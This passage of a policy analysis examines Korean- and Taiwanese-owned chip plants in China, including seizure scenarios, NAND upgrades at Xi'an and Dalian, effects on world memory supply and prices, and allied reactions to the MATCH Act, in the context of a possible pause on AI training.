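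South Korea can cut Wuxi's output within three months by stopping the EUV step, and resuming it could restore production about as quickly if the rest of the plant was still in good order. A coalition punishing a breach through Wuxi could stop only that step and keep sending spare parts. Stopping parts for the other plants would be a poor response to a breach lasting a few weeks, because China would barely notice the effect before the dispute was over.

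**If China took control**, output would probably fall faster at first. Korean and Taiwanese managers would leave or stop cooperating, head offices would cut their network links to the plants, and the new operators would have to find out which systems still worked. Most of the local staff would presumably stay. Within six months, YMTC engineers could be helping in Xi'an and Dalian, and SMIC engineers in Nanjing. Nanjing's customers design their chips to TSMC's rules, so SMIC would have to keep TSMC's process running or redesign the chips.

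Wuxi would need a different process. TrendForce notes that SK Hynix began using EUV only with 1a, so a Chinese operator might go back to the older 1z process if the recipes and masks were still on site, or install CXMT's process. Either would probably take a year or more, so the estimate for Wuxi falls almost to zero at six months and then rises.

By the end of two years, China might therefore get more chips from seized plants than from plants left with their owners under an embargo, because its engineers could mix Chinese and foreign machines as they liked, while Samsung would have to obey the South Korean government. But China would have had fewer memory chips than before for much of that time. Seizure looks like a bad response to a one-year pause, but a more tempting one if Beijing expected the embargo to last.

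China would also acquire the machines, spare parts and working recipes on the first day, whatever happened to output. YMTC has had no official support for its Lam machines since 2022, and Xi'an and Dalian could supply identical parts in large numbers. How many is unclear, because reports differ on the size of the plants. TrendForce cites a Korean report that puts Xi'an at 270,000 wafers a month and Dalian at 100,000, while other reports put them at about 100,000 and 60,000. Xi'an's conversion to chips with more layers, which take more work per wafer, could explain part of the gap there, but probably not all of it.

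Wuxi's lithography machines might be the most valuable equipment China could seize, because Chinese toolmakers can't yet replace them. SMIC uses similar DUV machines to make 7-nanometre processors. If one of those wafers needs twice as many passes through the most advanced DUV machines as a Wuxi memory wafer, Wuxi's machines could in theory handle about 90,000 logic wafers a month, half the number of memory wafers the plant makes now. SemiAnalysis puts SMIC's whole capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 60,000 a month this year. In practice the gain would be much smaller, because SMIC would have to move and realign the machines without ASML's help, find the other tools that logic chips need, and still face China's shortage of HBM. But a coalition worried about seizure should keep track of these machines even if the plant has stopped running.

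## Whether supplier governments would keep the limits in place

The coalition would have to refuse supplies for months, at least, to run the plants down. During that time, Samsung and SK Hynix would lose sales, and cloud companies in coalition countries would pay more for memory. The closest precedent is the American licensing policy of August 2025, which let the plants keep operating but not expand or upgrade, yet a little over a year later both Korean companies are upgrading their plants.

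### The upgrades at Xi'an and Dalian

Samsung began converting lines in its second Xi'an fab in the first half of 2026, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *三星、SK海力士加码中国NAND产能，西安、大连工厂投资明年前陆续落地* (2026). The old lines make NAND with about 128 layers, and the new ones make NAND with 286. 权 cites an October Reuters report that Samsung aimed to process 5,000 wafers a month on the new lines in December 2026 and 40,000 a year later. The Korean press gave higher numbers in November. Shaik (2026), in *Samsung may increase its NAND production to meet AI data center demand*, relays a plan to raise output fivefold by November 2027, which 凤凰网 reports as an increase from about 10,000 wafers a month to 50,000.

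Both figures for late 2027 fall within the 40,000 to 50,000 range that 快科技 reported in August. The starting figures are harder to reconcile, because a fab that already handled 10,000 wafers in November would be unlikely to aim for 5,000 in December. The Korean figures may measure what the installed machines could process, and the Reuters figures what Samsung expects to finish. Output runs well behind capacity because wafers spend about three months in a plant and engineers start new lines slowly. Samsung may also have raised its target between the two reports. On either set of figures, the new lines would grow at least fivefold in a year.

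SK Hynix plans a smaller upgrade at Dalian, from 192 layers to 240 or more. 快科技 says the company has also restarted construction there after a break of about four years.

Both companies say they are consulting closely with Washington. Samsung told Reuters that its upgrade complies with American export rules and that it is not expanding capacity or building a new fab. The claim about capacity may be true if capacity is counted in wafers, since a converted line replaces an old one and chips with more layers take longer to make. But 凤凰网 reports that Samsung is also installing a new electroplating line in an empty part of the cleanroom, with machines due around February.

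Counted in storage, Xi'an is certainly expanding. A wafer that moves from 128 layers to 286 holds more than twice as much data. If 40,000 of the site's 100,000 wafers a month made that move, Xi'an's storage output would rise by about a third without a single extra wafer. (The site may be larger than that. Samsung reportedly plans to convert only 20 to 30 per cent of the old lines. If those conversions supply even half of the extra 40,000 wafers, the old lines must handle at least 67,000 a month, so the 100,000 may count only the newer generations.)

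Reuters couldn't establish how much of the equipment Washington has licensed. When it asked the Bureau of Industry and Security, the bureau pointed to its 2025 statement, according to 凤凰网's *三星和SK海力士推进中国工厂NAND升级，计划生产286层芯片* (2026). People familiar with the matter said that SK Hynix has approval to make chips of up to 240 layers at Dalian. They added that the company might ask to develop chips of more than 300 layers there, to prepare for possible production in the United States, according to another 凤凰网 report, *消息称三星、SK海力士升级中国工厂，生产更先进闪存芯片* (2026). They didn't say when the approval came, so Washington may be honouring a promise made before August 2025, or officials may have later approved an upgrade that their public policy ruled out.

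The Xi'an conversion could be legal in several ways. Samsung may have bought American tools before its VEU status ended, or be relying on Japanese ones, which usually need only Tokyo's permission. Officials may also have counted new machines as replacements for worn-out ones. Samsung's next order for etching tools should be clearer evidence, because the company plans to finalize it by the end of this year and make the investment in the second half of 2027, long after its VEU status ended. If American toolmakers win the order and deliver, Washington will almost certainly have licensed an upgrade.

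Even after the upgrades, the plants would make chips with no more layers than YMTC's 294-layer chips, and would remain behind their owners' best technology, which in Samsung's case includes a prototype with more than 400 layers. This may reflect an unwritten rule, since an official worried about leaks could accept upgrades within those limits, much as BIS set its 2022 thresholds close to what Chinese chipmakers could already do. No official has described such a rule, though, and the pattern may be a coincidence.

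### The memory shortage and YMTC's rise

Washington had good commercial reasons to be lenient in 2026. The big cloud companies are on course to spend about $830 billion in capital this year, nearly 80 per cent more than last year, and AI servers account for more than half of DRAM demand, according to Global Times. TrendForce expects demand for NAND in enterprise drives to grow by 84 per cent in 2026 and another 55 per cent in 2027, 凤凰网 reports.

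Memory makers have moved production towards these buyers. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung and SK Hynix are upgrading Chinese factories* reports that they have slashed consumer production to make more of the profitable AI parts. *Samsung boosts Hwaseong DRAM capacity as it converts older NAND lines* (Chen, 2026) reports that Samsung has also shut an old NAND fab at Hwaseong in Korea and is adding DRAM capacity there. That makes commercial sense when DRAM is scarce, but it leaves Samsung more dependent on Xi'an for NAND. An official who refused tools for Xi'an this year would have limited the supply of drives to American data centres.

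That pressure is already easing for some kinds of NAND. Bank of America says the price of a common type fell by about 30 per cent in the third quarter as PC and phone makers cut their orders, though it expects data-centre drives to keep getting more expensive. If the shortage explains Washington's leniency, Washington is likely to become stricter in 2027 as supply catches up. If it stays lenient, the shortage was probably not the main reason.

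The owners' other argument is that the limits help a Chinese rival. YMTC's share of China's NAND market rose from 28 per cent in 2025 to 38.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Omdia figures that 권 cites. Samsung's share fell from 36 to 33.5 per cent over the same period, and SK Hynix's from 20 to 17. Reuters reported that American restrictions had slowed upgrades at the Korean-owned plants, and that they had lost market share as a result.

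The restrictions can explain only part of the change. YMTC gained 10.5 percentage points, but the Korean firms lost only 5.5 between them. The other 5 points came from suppliers such as Micron and Japan's Kioxia, which don't make NAND in China. YMTC has also been building quickly. Korean industry sources expect its monthly capacity in late 2027 to be about 70 per cent higher than two years earlier, and a better Xi'an plant wouldn't stop that.

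The owners could make the same complaint more forcefully during a pause, because a full cut-off would give YMTC and CXMT nearly all of the owners' Chinese customers. Governments that only wanted to stop frontier training could tolerate YMTC selling more drives, since storage hardly limits training, but those that also wanted to hold back China's chip industry would see each gain by YMTC as a reason to relax the cut-off.

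### What closing the plants would do to world supply

The table estimates how much of the world's memory the plants make. It assumes that Samsung has 30 per cent of the world NAND market and uses the shares given earlier for the rest.

| Plant | Share of owner's output | Owner's share of world market | Plant's share of world supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an (NAND) | 30–40% | 30% (assumed) | 9–12% |
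| Dalian (NAND) | 40–45% | 18.5% | 7–8% |
| Both NAND plants | — | — | 16–20% |
| Wuxi (DRAM) | 30–40% | 29% | A little under 10%, after allowing for HBM |
| Nanjing (logic) | About 3% | — | No memory |

Closing all four would remove between a sixth and a fifth of the world's NAND and nearly a tenth of its DRAM. Data centres would lose a larger share of their supply, because Samsung and SK Hynix together have 56 per cent of the market for enterprise drives.

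The NAND loss would turn the surplus expected in 2027 into a shortage. TrendForce expects the industry to ship 25 to 30 per cent more storage that year. It also expects demand for enterprise drives, which make up 45 per cent of total demand this year, to grow by 55 per cent and reach 57 per cent of the total in 2027. This implies that total demand will grow by about 22 per cent. If both NAND plants closed for all of 2027, supply would grow by only 5 to 14 per cent, leaving it roughly 7 to 14 per cent short of what buyers wanted at current prices.

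Past accidents give some idea of what would happen to prices. The closest precedent is a fire in September 2013 at the Wuxi plant, which then made roughly a tenth of the world's DRAM. Spot prices rose by about a fifth within days. The shock to hard disk supply was bigger in late 2011, when floods in Thailand cut world shipments by more than a quarter in three months and the average price of a drive rose by nearly 30 per cent. In February 2022 contaminated materials ruined a large batch of NAND at two Japanese plants, and TrendForce forecast a price rise of 5 to 10 per cent for the next quarter. But by the end of that year NAND prices were falling steeply because buyers had cut their orders.

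In the fire and the floods, prices rose by about one to two per cent for each per cent of supply lost. At that rate, closing the plants would raise NAND prices by roughly 16 to 40 per cent and DRAM prices by 10 to 20 per cent. This estimate is crude, and could be too low for a tight market or for a closure that buyers expected to last. A cut-off would lower output over several months, giving buyers time to find other suppliers.

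Even the top of that range is small compared with the increase buyers have just faced. Gartner's forecast, cited earlier, put NAND prices in the second half of 2026 at three and a half times their level a year before. Economies that absorbed that increase could probably absorb another 40 per cent. But ministers who closed the plants would be blamed for every later rise in phone prices, while no government had to defend the 2026 increase as its own decision.

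### Seoul and Taipei on the revocation

Neither Seoul nor Taipei fought the 2025 revocation in public. South Korea's trade ministry said it had told Washington how much the plants mattered to the world's chip supply and would keep talking to limit the harm to Korean companies. Taiwan's economics ministry said the change would make the Nanjing plant's operations less predictable but wouldn't hurt the competitiveness of Taiwan's industry.

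The difference in tone between Taiwan and South Korea fits what each had at stake. TSMC's Nanjing plant is a small part of the company, while the Korean-owned plants in China make a third or more of some of their owners' main products. Both governments tried to soften the American decision, and neither threatened to stop cooperating. The annual licences gave them much of what they needed before the revocation took effect.

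### The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea on the MATCH Act

The Dutch government has fought the MATCH Act much harder. Its foreign ministry called measures that reach beyond US borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the first priority was to get the Act removed from the defence bill (Xinhua, 2026, *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill*). He said that if Congress passed it anyway, the Dutch would ask the US administration not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

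Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December and planned to raise it at the G20 summit in Miami, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". France said every EU trade instrument remained available, but that it would not react impulsively.

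ASML has a lot to lose from the controls. Chinese customers accounted for 29.1 per cent of its sales in 2025, about €9.5 billion, and it expects about 20 per cent this year. JPMorgan estimates that the controls could cut its 2028 revenue by 10 per cent (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster.

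The Dutch government might comply in the end, judging by its record. It criticised American restrictions in 2023 but introduced its own controls on ASML's machines the same year, and it has tightened them several times since, Stan notes. Most European objections are also to Washington dictating the rules, so they might not apply to a pause the Dutch had helped design. The loss of sales would remain, and it would be larger than under the Act if the coalition also cut off the four plants.

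Tokyo and Seoul have been much quieter. Japan also has something at stake, since Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon face the same compliance demands as ASML, but it may prefer to negotiate in private. It is also in its own trade dispute with Beijing. In September it protested against Chinese measures that will limit Japanese exports of a key chipmaking chemical, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026).

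South Korea's interests are mixed. 고 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*, says the Act could make it harder to expand and convert the Korean plants in China, and that the exemption will be decisive. But the Act would also slow YMTC and CXMT, which could help Samsung and SK Hynix in the long run. With the exemption, Korean firms would keep their Chinese plants while their Chinese rivals lost access to tools. ASML would only lose customers, which may be one reason the Dutch are complaining and the Koreans are not. Seoul may also be keeping quiet because it is trying to avoid American tariffs.

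### A weak coalition or a deliberate price

The exceptions for the plants can be read as weakness. Washington waived its 2022 rules for the plants within days and issued annual licences around the time VEU status ended, and the companies are now upgrading under a policy that forbids it. Each time a limit threatened to cost a friendly company a lot of money, Washington made an exception. This suggests that in a pause the coalition would announce firm limits and then grant exceptions until the limits restricted little.

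American policy on AI chips is stronger evidence for this reading than anything at the plants. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 accelerator in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. A pause would have to withhold accelerators, yet Washington was prepared to allow their sale when only money and a lead over China were at stake. Congress is now trying to write stricter limits into law, but a law still depends on a president willing to enforce it, as Sjoerdsma's plan to ask for non-enforcement shows.

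The other reading is that the exceptions help secure South Korea's cooperation. A coalition can't withhold HBM without Seoul, and Seoul is more likely to help if Samsung and SK Hynix can keep their plants. Lee similarly argues that Washington risks burdening the companies whose investment and cooperation it needs. The exceptions would have little downside in a pause, because extra NAND from Xi'an would do almost nothing for Chinese training.

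Washington's refusals also fit this reading. Every exception for the plants has excluded EUV machines, and ASML has never shipped one to China. The Commerce Department also held up the tool licence for Dalian's second building, even with the New York investment at stake, which shows that Washington does not give way to every commercial demand.

It is harder to believe that the exceptions were deliberate from the start. A government offering exceptions in exchange for cooperation would normally settle the terms before imposing a limit, and would ask for something specific. The 2022 waivers look more like a hurried fix. The exemption in the MATCH Act comes closer to a deliberate exchange, since Congress would set it in advance and make it depend on continued foreign ownership. But the text does not require South Korea to do anything in return.

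The limits that have held best are on things that are easy to identify. Everyone involved can agree on what an EUV machine is, only ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has to license each export. What counts as an "upgrade" is a matter of opinion, and SK Hynix and the Commerce Department disagree about whether filling an empty cleanroom adds capacity. HBM is more like EUV, because only a few companies make it in volume. Accelerators are just as easy to define, but they have many more buyers and an active smuggling trade, and the H200 decision shows that a clear definition doesn't keep a limit in place if the government wants to allow sales.

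A coalition could make its exception for the plants easier to defend by setting numerical limits before a pause began, such as caps on each plant's layer count and monthly wafer output. Samsung and SK Hynix would then know what they could invest in, and Seoul would have less reason to reopen the question every December. The allies could also check whether Washington was keeping to the terms, which they can't do while the licences are secret.
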